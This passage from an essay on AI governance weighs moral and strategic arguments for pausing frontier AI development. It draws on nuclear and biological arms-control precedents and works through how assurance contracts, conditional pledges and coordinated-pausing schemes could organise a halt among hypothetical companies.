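Many people who want companies to stop alone base their case on a moral claim rather than on such a calculation. They say it is wrong to build something that may kill everyone, whatever anyone else does. This claim is deontological, meaning it judges the act itself and not only its consequences. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist but still finds the claim persuasive. He thinks a company needs an extremely good reason to keep building such a thing, and Alexander tries to give one in his argument for Plan C.

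Buterin argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and that Plan C fails this test. Its supporters say that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they must build it before the bad guys do. Openly nationalist supporters of an AI race make the same argument. If every company and country that trusts itself follows this reasoning, they all race. Buterin adds that in many conflicts the other side has an equally good reason to believe it is right.

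Alexander replied that if people try hard for a bargain and fail, they should not press the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger of what the better side is building. In one of his own comparisons, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building an arsenal to threaten everyone with extinction, and a second is racing to finish its own arsenal sooner, so that it can seize power and disarm the first. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the first country should reward or punish the second.

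The right comparison depends partly on how dangerous the careful company's own AI would be. If Alder's system had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and Cedar's had a 30 percent chance, building first would look more like self-defence. If Alder's chance were 25 percent, building first would look more like Pace's second arsenal. But a strict duty not to build such a system would apply even at 1 percent, because that is still an enormous risk of killing everyone.

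The moral claim is also stricter than the strategic proposals. Irving would let a company resume if nobody followed, and Lifland would let the United States resume if talks with China failed. Someone who believes building the system is wrong in itself could welcome either pause but would have to oppose the restart.

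## What happened when rivals in other fields halted first, or only together?

Governments have tried both unilateral and conditional halts with nuclear and biological weapons, and biologists once suspended some of their own experiments. We cannot derive a success rate for AI from these cases, because several belong to one long dispute over nuclear testing and so influenced one another, and because people remember the famous halts better than those that came to nothing. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, studied three of these cases for the United Nations' disarmament research institute and warned against generalising from so few.

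| Halt | Who began it, and on what terms | How others responded | How others could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Soviet Union, unless the US went on testing | The US and Britain offered a one-year joint halt | Each side's own instruments | Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet Union, for five months, or longer if the US stopped | The US kept testing | Each side's own instruments | Soviet Union resumed in 1987 |
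| Biological weapons, 1969 | US, without conditions | Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972 | US openness, but no inspections under the ban | Soviet Union cheated for two decades |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | US, without conditions | Soviet Union announced similar cuts | No agreed checks | Large cuts, but no treaty |
| Nuclear tests, 1992 | US law, with an exception after 1996 if another state tested | China and France tested until 1996 | Each side's own instruments | US has still not resumed |
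| Test-ban treaty, 1996 | Nobody first: 44 named states must ratify | Nine are missing | Worldwide sensor network | Not in force, though testing has nearly stopped |
| Genetic engineering, 1974 | Eleven American scientists, until they understood the hazards better | Other scientists joined | Colleagues and funders | Safety rules replaced it |

### The test halt that collapsed

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear tests. It had just finished a very large series and reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with tests it had already scheduled. Eisenhower, in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), complained that the promise came "in bold headlines" and the exception "in small type". The Americans held their tests, and the Soviets were testing again by the autumn.

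According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the announcement still put Washington under great political pressure. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing. All three nuclear powers then hurried through some last tests.

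The Soviets kept testing for a few days after the talks opened on 31 October. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) declared that the United States was no longer bound by its offer but would continue the halt anyway "for the time being". The Soviets soon stopped too, and none of the three tested for almost three years, even though the American promise formally expired at the end of 1959. In the talks, the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected they would be spies.

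On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after many months of secret preparation. It held more than 40 tests in two months. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until the following spring. Together, the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

The collapse made later American governments wary. Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, wrote that the country had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium". That summer the three powers banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where other countries could detect them fairly easily. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those out, and underground testing became routine. An AI agreement that covered only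 large training runs could similarly move effort into research that outsiders find harder to see.

### Gorbachev's long wait

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until January, and longer if the United States stopped too. President Reagan saw it mainly as propaganda. Gorbachev had told him only a day before announcing it publicly, and Reagan argued that the Soviets had "finished their tests" while the Americans still had new weapons to develop. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that officials who remembered 1961 were determined "never to be taken in again".

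Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing several times. In December 1985 he also offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States joined, a striking change, Time reported, after 25 years of Soviet refusals. The United States instead invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada. A year later, senior Soviet officials warned that continuing the halt might harm the country's security, since the United States had held 23 tests in the meantime. Their memo, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), recommended that the Soviet Union resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, and stop again whenever the United States agreed to stop. The United States tested in February 1987, and the Soviet Union then resumed.

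Gorbachev failed to persuade Reagan but had more success with other Americans. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) describes a petition for a joint halt that gained over a million signatures in three months. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding tests above one kiloton, but the Senate did not agree. The two governments began expert talks on testing, which helped lead to joint measurements of nuclear explosions in 1988.

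In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to nuclear testing, and this time Congress responded. Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, credits that halt with prompting the bill that became the American test ban a year later. But the Cold War was ending, and protests in Kazakhstan had already closed the main Soviet test site, so it is hard to say how much the Soviet example contributed. The American law also came seven years after Gorbachev's first halt.

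### A renunciation and a secret programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without making this conditional on other countries' actions. He gave up little, since his scientific advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable on the battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also kept its chemical weapons, which officials valued more.

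The Americans then tried to show that they meant it by destroying their stocks, converting weapons facilities to other uses and inviting the Soviet health minister to see one of them. Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but they then agreed to a separate ban on biological ones. In August 1971 the two governments presented identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections, opened for signature in 1972.

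The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. A Russian scholar cited by Bidgood and Revill thought the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances, whatever the United States did to prove them.

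The biological weapons case is the most worrying one for AI. A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment, just as a data centre can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Nixon could tolerate being deceived because he had given up weapons he did not much want. A company that halted AI development while a rival secretly continued might lose its entire position in the field.

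### The withdrawals of 1991 and Osgood's theory

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow left American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range weapons from its ships, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He would do this regardless of what the Soviet Union did, but he also listed steps he hoped it would take.

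Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and some additions, including the new halt to testing. In January 1992 Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further reductions within a day of each other. The governments did not agree on a system for checking these cuts and never wrote them into a treaty. Russia did not adopt everything Bush had suggested.

The exchange resembles "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT, a strategy that the American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a modest conciliatory step in advance, invites the other to reciprocate without demanding it, and carries out the step on schedule. The step is easy to check and small enough that the first side can still defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next step is larger. If it does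 not, the first side keeps offering small steps for a while but answers any attempt to exploit them.

For example, Alder could announce that it will wait 14 days before using any new model for AI research. If Birch adopts the same rule, Alder could extend its wait to 30 days and invite Birch to match it. Neither company risks much in any round, and each learns whether the other keeps its word.

Bush followed several of Osgood's rules, but he began with a large package rather than a small step, and he acted mainly because he was worried about the security of Soviet weapons. Osgood designed GRIT for enemies who deeply distrusted each other, but by 1991 the American and Soviet governments were cooperating closely, had largely finished modernising their arsenals, and wanted to save money. Bush also had a diplomat brief Gorbachev and then telephoned Gorbachev before going on television.

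Gorbachev's 1985 halt was a harder test of Osgood's idea, and Reagan did not match it. Bidgood and Revill suggest that a state is more likely to match a rival's first step when weapons development has levelled off on both sides. If they are right, AI companies are in a poor position to match each other's halts now, because their models are improving faster than before.

### A law with an exit

The American law of October 1992 made a long-term ban on nuclear tests conditional on other countries. It halted tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996 for purposes such as making warheads safer. After that, it banned underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The sponsors had attached the ban to a spending bill that included money for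 President Bush's home state of Texas, and he reluctantly signed it.

China had not stopped nuclear testing. In July 1993 President Clinton warned that he would prepare to resume U.S. tests if another country tested, and China tested that October. Von Hippel, who had just joined Clinton's staff, argued that if the United States resumed, Russia and Britain would follow. China held eight tests by July 1996 and France held six in 1995 and 1996, but the United States, Russia and Britain held none.

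India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which ended the US testing ban under its own terms, and North Korea has tested six times since. The United States still has not resumed testing. Eisenhower also kept to his halt in November 1958 when Soviet tests released him from it. A government or company with the right to resume may still decide that resuming would hurt it more than continuing the halt. The United States had already held 1,054 tests and had much better computer simulations than its rivals, so renewed testing would probably have helped those rivals more than it helped the United States.

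The American weapons laboratories also had a financial reason to accept the ban. In the spring of 1993 they wanted to hold the 15 tests the law allowed, but the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, was not convinced the tests were necessary. As von Hippel remembers it, a laboratory director told her, in effect, that the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing. The White House later guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year. The laboratories used that money to build new simulations and experiments that let them check the warheads without exploding any.

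### The treaty that needs 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, so the list includes every country then thought able to build a bomb.

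This rule protects each state from being bound while a nuclear rival remains free, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto over the treaty taking effect. Nine of the required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. By September 2026 a 179th country had ratified, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but the treaty still cannot take effect without all 44.

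States began building the monitoring system without waiting for the treaty to take effect. It now has 321 stations and 16 laboratories across 89 countries and makes a large test very hard to hide. But on-site inspections, which would be most useful for settling disputes about very small tests, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

No country has openly held a nuclear test explosion since North Korea in 2017, but the halt is under strain. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which both deny. American officials have claimed since 2019 that Russia has held experiments with a small nuclear yield. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* notes that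 the State Department's compliance reports had not made this charge before.

The United States also alleges that China secretly tests nuclear weapons in underground spaces that muffle the explosion. Americans recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). In November 2026, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, warned that a single test could set off a "domino effect" (Sputnik, *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”*, 2026).

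### A pause among scientists

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. They said they would put off two kinds of experiment, and asked scientists everywhere to do the same, until the hazards were better understood or could be contained.

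Other scientists appear to have complied, although nobody inspected their laboratories. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that depended on its risk. The US government issued detailed rules the following year.

Berg's group resembles the AI researchers who now want their field to slow down, and its pause had a clear scope and next step. But it covered only a few experiments for about seven months, and most of the people affected were academics who depended on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion. Biotechnology was not yet an industry, and Herbert Boyer, one of the signers, co-founded Genentech in 1976, after the pause ended. AI companies, by contrast, face investors and customers who expect new models.

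### Less time and less to see

Gorbachev could wait 18 months for the Americans to respond because his arsenal still deterred an attack while they kept testing. On the estimates given earlier, a leading AI company that paused alone would fall behind its American rivals within about three months, and a country that did so would probably lose its lead within a year. That favours a pause like Irving's, which ends if nobody follows. The exchange of 1991 was quick enough for such a pause, but the American law came far too long after Gorbachev's first halt.

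Distant instruments can record the ground shaking from a nuclear explosion without anyone's permission. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal, since a busy data centre may only be serving customers. Even in nuclear testing, governments still argue about who is cheating with very small explosions, and a much wider range of AI training would be open to the same dispute.

The lesson about when to take a first step applies more easily to AI. In 1958 and 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing just after a burst of tests, and American presidents concluded that it was giving up little. Anthropic's November delay raised a similar suspicion. A company would be more convincing if it stopped shortly before a training run it was plainly ready to start and let outsiders see its original schedule.

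A company that halts must also decide how easily it could restart. In 1961 the United States needed months to return to atmospheric testing, which gave the Soviet Union a head start, and Kennedy later kept the test programme ready to resume. If Alder halts but keeps its research team and chips ready, Birch gains less by cheating. But Bidgood and Revill advise that states hoping others will follow them should choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and a halt that a company could end in a week meets neither condition.

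## How would an assurance contract for a halt work?

A company that signs an assurance contract has to stop training only if enough of its rivals also sign. Until then it can keep training, so it doesn't risk stopping alone.

### A contract for five companies

Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm do all the world's frontier development, with Alder and Birch in front. They negotiate a contract with these terms:

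- Pledge: each signer will stop all training and research that would make its models more capable, for at least six months.
- Parties: the five companies by name, and any company they control.
- Participation threshold: four signatures, which must include Alder's and Birch's.
- Deadline: 30 April 2027.
- Holder: a law firm that does no other work for the five. It keeps each signature secret until there are enough.
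- Binding event: the firm's written notice that there are enough.
- If the deadline passes first: the firm destroys the signatures and everyone is as free as before.

The contract opens on 1 March. Cedar signs a week later, Dogwood on 29 March and Alder on 12 April, and all three carry on training. On 26 April Birch becomes the fourth company to sign, and the firm sends its notice the same day. The contract now binds these four companies, but not Elm, which never signs. None of the four has stopped yet. By 3 May each has given inspectors a list of the training runs and experiments it has in progress, and at noon on 10 May all four stop.

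If Birch had refused, Cedar would have lost almost nothing by signing first, and its rivals would not have known that it had signed. Under these terms, Cedar never has to halt with fewer than three others, or while a leader that refused to sign carries on. Birch could still sign and then continue in secret, so the contract might let each company wait to halt until inspectors are at work in all four. Cedar also has to accept that Elm is still training. A threshold of five would solve that problem but give Elm a veto, like the one each of 44 states has over the nuclear test-ban treaty.

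The contract should also say whether a company may withdraw its signature before the notice goes out. Allowing withdrawal means that many signatories could pull out on the last day. But if signatures are binding, Birch can watch for seven weeks while Cedar is unable to withdraw. A shorter deadline would reduce Birch's advantage.

The halt need not start soon after the contract takes effect. The companies could agree in April to stop only when one of their models fails a certain test, which might happen in a month or in five years. That would give everyone time to set up inspections before the halt begins.

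### Why companies that want a halt might still not sign

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the problem with a town that can save itself from a flood only by building a six-foot dike. Some people may stay at home because they fear wasting their effort on a dike that never gets high enough, and others because they expect their neighbours to finish it without them. The mayor can reassure the first group by promising that work will begin only if enough people volunteer. But this promise does not remove the incentive to free-ride, because each person gains 900 if everybody helps and 950 if they stay at home while the rest build the dike.

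The mayor could instead announce that work will begin only if everyone in town agrees to help. Then nobody can gain by staying home, because the dike wouldn't be built without them. But nobody coming is still a stable outcome, because if each person expects somebody else to stay away, nobody has a reason even to walk to the town hall.

Signing would be harder for AI companies, because it takes lawyers and board meetings, and a leak could frighten investors. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a joint halt was worth 4 to each company and a race was worth 2. Suppose signing lowers a company's payoff by 0.1 and the contract needs all five signatures. Alder should then sign if it sees more than a 5 percent chance that the other four will. But if Alder gives each of them a 45 percent chance of signing, independently of the rest, the chance that all four sign is only about 4 percent. All five companies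 could reason this way and not sign, even though each would prefer a joint halt to a race.

### Paying the signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises to pay each signer a bonus, F, if fewer than the required number of people, K, sign. If K or more sign, each signer pays S towards a project that is worth V to each person. A signer therefore gets either F or V − S. If both are positive and K is the size of the whole group, signing is better than refusing, whatever the others do, because a single refusal stops the project. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a person pays $80 for something worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if the others join and the bonus if they don't.

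In a contract to halt, S is what a company gives up by stopping and V is what it gains when everyone stops. If the bonus is worth 0.2 in the example above, Alder gets 2.1 by signing a contract that fails and 2 by refusing, so it should sign even if it is certain that somebody else will refuse. The bonus has to be larger than what a company loses by signing, but it can be much smaller than what the company would lose by halting, because the sponsor pays it only when there is no halt.

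*Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) compares conditional refunds of this general kind to deposit insurance. Savers who know the government will cover their losses have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, so the insurer seldom has to pay. In Tabarrok's model, the sponsor never has to pay because everybody signs.

That result depends on everybody preferring the project to nothing. Suppose a sponsor offers each company $500 million and requires all five signatures, but Elm would never halt on any terms. The other four can sign without risking a halt, and the sponsor owes them $2 billion when the contract fails. They might even pay Elm to refuse. A threshold of four would let the contract succeed without Elm, but it brings back free-riding, because a company that expects the other four to sign may do better by staying out. Tabarrok finds that the stable outcomes then have exactly as many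 signers as the contract needs, but this doesn't determine which company stays out.

A sponsor has to know a good deal about what each company wants. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value a project above some minimum. In one of Tabarrok's examples with a large group, the sponsor knows only the range of values people might place on the project, and the contract that earns the sponsor the most succeeds just half the time.

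### Who could pay the bonus?

Tabarrok envisioned an entrepreneur who would profit from the signers' payments when a contract succeeded. A halt brings in no money, so a sponsor would need another reason to take the risk. A government has the most to gain from avoiding a catastrophe and could easily afford $2 billion, but it would be promising public money to some of the world's richest companies if they failed to agree. A philanthropist might be able to sponsor a contract for less. If a bonus of $50 million per company were enough to cover the cost and embarrassment of signing, the sponsor of a five-company contract could lose at most $200 million, since no bonus is due when all five sign.

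The companies could also fund the bonus themselves. Each would pay a deposit at the start, and any company that later refused to sign would forfeit its deposit to those that signed. But Elm has no reason to pay a deposit it expects to lose. A law could require the deposit, though a government willing to pass that law might prefer to order the halt directly.

A large bonus could change what the companies believe about one another. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) shows that sponsors of strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, so an offer is evidence that a project is good. If a philanthropist had spoken privately to all five companies and then staked $200 million on their signing, each would have some reason to think the others were serious.

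### Experiments with refund bonuses

Experimenters have tested these bonuses mostly by asking people to raise money for a project. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reported the first experiment, in which people responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicts, with some systematic deviations.

A later experiment gives a better idea of how large the effect is. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students in groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars to a project. Each student knew only what the project was worth to them, which was between 20 and 100 dollars. On average, its total value to the group was twice its cost. Everyone could see the pledges as they came in.

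- With a plain refund, 43.5 percent of projects reached the target.
- With a refund plus a 20 percent bonus, 60.5 percent did.
- When only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus, 67 percent did.

The difference in results between the two kinds of bonus may be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the sponsor less. In the groups without a bonus, projects that started slowly tended to fail by a wide margin. When late pledges also earned the bonus, many students waited until the last few seconds and then misjudged what the others would do. A sponsor of the five-company contract could therefore offer the bonus only to companies that signed in March, which would give Birch a reason not to wait.

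A newer experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), comes closer to the position of a company like Elm. Several owners had to agree to sell for a sale to go through, and an owner who refused could earn more than those who sold. *Breaking Ground* reports that by the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of agreements to sell by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

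These experiments probably make the contract look easier than it would be for AI companies. The students in the 2021 study earned about $26 each, and the software collected their money as soon as a project succeeded, so nobody could pledge and then secretly keep the money. AI companies would worry mainly that a rival would pledge to halt and then secretly continue development.

### Promises that wait for each other

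Campaigners have asked companies for a public pledge, which is simpler than a contract. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to SFist (2026), its one demand was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development "if every other lab does the same".

"Does the same" could mean that every other company pauses or that it makes the same commitment. If it means pausing, all five chief executives could sign and keep training indefinitely, because each would be waiting for the others to pause. If it means committing, the halt starts when the fifth one signs. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of the group's marches, quotes a version that requires the others to pause "credibly", which calls for evidence but still doesn't specify who pauses first. In July, Michael Trazzi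 announced a march of about 200 people whose demand also made the promise depend on China, so signatures from every American company would not have been enough to start a halt.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a rule that resolves such circular conditions. Each person states how many people must contribute before he or she will. A central body then finds the largest group whose conditions all hold at once, and only that group contributes.

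The law firm in the example could apply the same rule. It would start by assuming that all five companies halt, then strike out any whose condition fails, and check the rest again until no more drop out. Suppose Alder will halt if at least one other company does, Birch and Cedar will each halt if at least two others do, and Dogwood and Elm will each halt only if all four others do. Every condition holds when all five halt, so all five must halt. If Elm refuses to take part, the firm strikes out Elm and then Dogwood, whose condition now fails. Alder, Birch and Cedar each still have two others halting with them, so those three must halt. A condition could also name specific rivals. For example, Birch could say that it will halt only if Alder does.

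Under this rule each company sets its own threshold, so the companies don't have to negotiate a single one. AI Lab Watch asked companies to explain how they could get assurance about one another, and the rule gives them a way to do so. A company could write down its condition, deposit it with the firm and publish the text without waiting for others to do the same.

*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested the rule on groups of five over 20 rounds. In each round, every player either kept ten points or put them into a project that gave each of the five players six points per contribution. A player always earned more by keeping the points, yet each got 30 if everyone contributed and ten if nobody did. Over the last ten rounds, players who could set conditions contributed 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those who could only say yes or no.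 In a harder version, each player had a 20 percent chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew who else was in that position. Among the players who did benefit, the rates were 81 and 53 percent.

In the early rounds, conditions made little difference, since players needed practice to find terms that worked. AI companies may get only one attempt at a long halt, so they could practise on something small first, such as a joint two-week pause.

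### Pausing when any model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing*, the GovAI design described earlier, calls for a pause only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who wrote the paper in 2023, divide the scheme into five steps: testing, a pause by the developer whose model failed, a pause by other developers on similar models, an investigation and a restart. During the investigation, the first developer contains the model, studies why it failed and makes it safer. The paper describes four ways of running the scheme.

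| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing test results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | The developer | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
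| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett would eventually like a legal requirement, but in 2023 they thought a shared auditor was the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. The auditor would give every model the same tests, and its access to the models would give it some chance of noticing a developer that kept going when it should have halted. Its decisions could cost a company billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept that risk only if they trust the auditor and their main competitors join too. A participation threshold would meet the second condition. The auditor could hold the signed agreements and bring them into force only when enough of the named companies had signed.

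### A pledge for researchers

Employees could try to slow the work without their employers' agreement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have researchers promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier company make the same promise. They could take unpaid leave or a sabbatical, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests surveying researchers on whether they would accept any version.

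Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. A website would publish only a running count for each company, without naming it, and the signatories' names would become public only if the pledge took effect. The proposal gives 27, 98 and 125 as example counts. If the pledge required 50 signatures at each company, it would not take effect until 23 more people signed at the first, even though 223 had signed at the other two.

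The secrecy is meant to protect researchers, who could lose their jobs for walking out. Someone on an American H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face closer government attention. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address. People could also revoke their pledges, so the count could fall just as it neared the threshold.

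N would have to be large to slow development much. Even *Pacing the Frontier*, which required no sacrifice from its signers, drew only about a tenth of Anthropic's staff on its first day, and smaller shares of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. A walkout of that size would leave each company with most of its staff. One reader of the proposal also noted that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. A walkout would probably do more by alarming governments, which is one of its stated aims. According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would strengthen the case for government action by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. But politicians could equally take a low count as a sign that the people who know AI best are not very worried.

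### What stops, and what sets it off

A contract has to list the work that stops. Alaga and Schuett include fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and the publication of related research. They would also restrict access to similar models already on sale, which goes further than most proposals for a halt, but they don't say how similar a model must be. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting how much capability a company may gain from safety work during the pause. Companies should prepare for a pause by finding other uses for their computers and not promising customers a release date.

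The trigger could be a failed test or a used-up risk allowance. The allowance limits the total chance of catastrophe that the companies may create before they must stop. Suppose the four signers share a limit of 2 percent. If it is divided into separate allowances of 0.5 percentage points and Alder uses up its allowance first, Alder must stop while its rivals continue, which the contract was supposed to prevent. If the 2 percent is instead pooled and all four stop when it is gone, each has a reason to use it before the others do, because a dangerous experiment that uses 0.4 points benefits only the company that runs it but brings the halt closer for all four.

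The companies could instead have separate allowances and all stop as soon as one of them exceeds its own. A company that was behind might then take a reckless risk on purpose, to stop the leaders while it caught up. *Coordinated Pausing* warns of similar abuse with failed tests. Followers might want to trigger a pause, and leaders might trigger one dishonestly to delay their competitors. The contract could discourage this by making the company that set off the halt restart last. But a company would be tempted to hide a failed test if it expected a penalty for reporting it, so the penalty should apply only if the auditor finds that the company was reckless or dishonest.

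### Who ends the halt, and how they restart

If the companies decide together when to resume, those whose models passed will usually want to start before the one whose model failed. An outside auditor has less at stake. Alaga and Schuett suggest that it may make sense to set a higher standard for resuming than for continuing, so that a model that failed must pass harder and more varied tests than before.

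The contract also needs a rule for when the auditor can't tell whether a model is safe, which Karnofsky described as the "grey zone". The halt could end after six months unless the auditor finds danger, or it could last until the auditor finds safety. Companies would sign the six-month version more readily, but it offers less protection, and a company that wants to resume would only have to keep the evidence unclear until the deadline.

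*Coordinated Pausing* recommends that the pause slow capabilities research as well as product releases, to limit the burst of progress that can follow a halt. The contract could also control the restart. All four companies might resume on the same day, with each company's training runs limited to one and a half times the size of its largest run before the halt. After the auditor had tested the results, the limit would rise by half again. A company that had planned to triple its scale at once would need three steps, with a test after each.

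A limit based on each company's own past runs would preserve Alder's and Birch's lead, while a single limit for everyone would let Cedar and Dogwood catch up. The companies have to agree on which limit to use before anyone signs, because by the time of the restart each will know exactly what it stands to gain.

### What happens after a breach

Under the simplest rule, one breach by any company releases all of them from the halt. This discourages cheating, because a company that cheats would lose the whole halt, but it also makes the halt fragile. Suppose each company has a 2 percent chance each month of breaking some minor rule by mistake, or appearing to. With four companies, the chance of getting through a year without such an incident is about 38 percent. A company that regretted signing could use the first late report as an excuse to leave.

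A graded response would keep the halt going through small breaches:

- For a late or incomplete report, the company corrects it and pays for an extra inspection.
- For a small forbidden experiment, it deletes the results and restarts a month after the others.
- For a forbidden training run, it deletes the model, pays a large penalty and restarts several months after the others.
- If it refuses to delete the model, the others may train up to the level that model has reached, but no further.
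- If it keeps going, the contract ends.

Financial penalties alone would not be enough for serious breaches. Alaga and Schuett point out that courts often can't force a company to keep a contract, so it may choose to break it and pay. They suggest making the penalty very large and tying it to revenue. But if a secret training run would add $100 billion to a company's value and the auditor had an even chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion, which few companies could pay. Making the company delete the model would take away most of what it gained by cheating, though its staff would remember what they had learned. Cloud providers could also write the pause into their terms of service and cut off computing power to a company that broke it, but this would work only on companies that rent their computers.

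The auditor should quickly decide how serious a breach is. Irving objected to conditional promises because companies hesitate over unclear evidence about their rivals, and they would hesitate here too if each had to judge the others for itself. A ruling within, say, two weeks would leave less time for suspicion to spread. The last two steps allow the other companies to resume but don't require it, and they might keep to the halt anyway, as Eisenhower did in 1958.

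## Who gains by staying out, and what can the others do?

Elm, the company that never signed the five-company contract, gets a safer world without giving anything up. This kind of free-riding is easier when there are more than two parties. If Alder and Birch were the only two companies and Birch refused to sign, Alder would usually keep developing too, and Birch would gain nothing by refusing. With five companies, the other four may still find a halt worthwhile without Elm, and Elm can count on them to halt.

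Suppose each company that halts makes all five safer by 1 unit, itself included, at a cost to itself of 3.

| Companies that halt | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

Without a contract, nobody halts. A company that halts loses 3 and gains only 1 in return, so it ends up 2 worse off whatever the others do. Yet if all five halted, each would gain 2.

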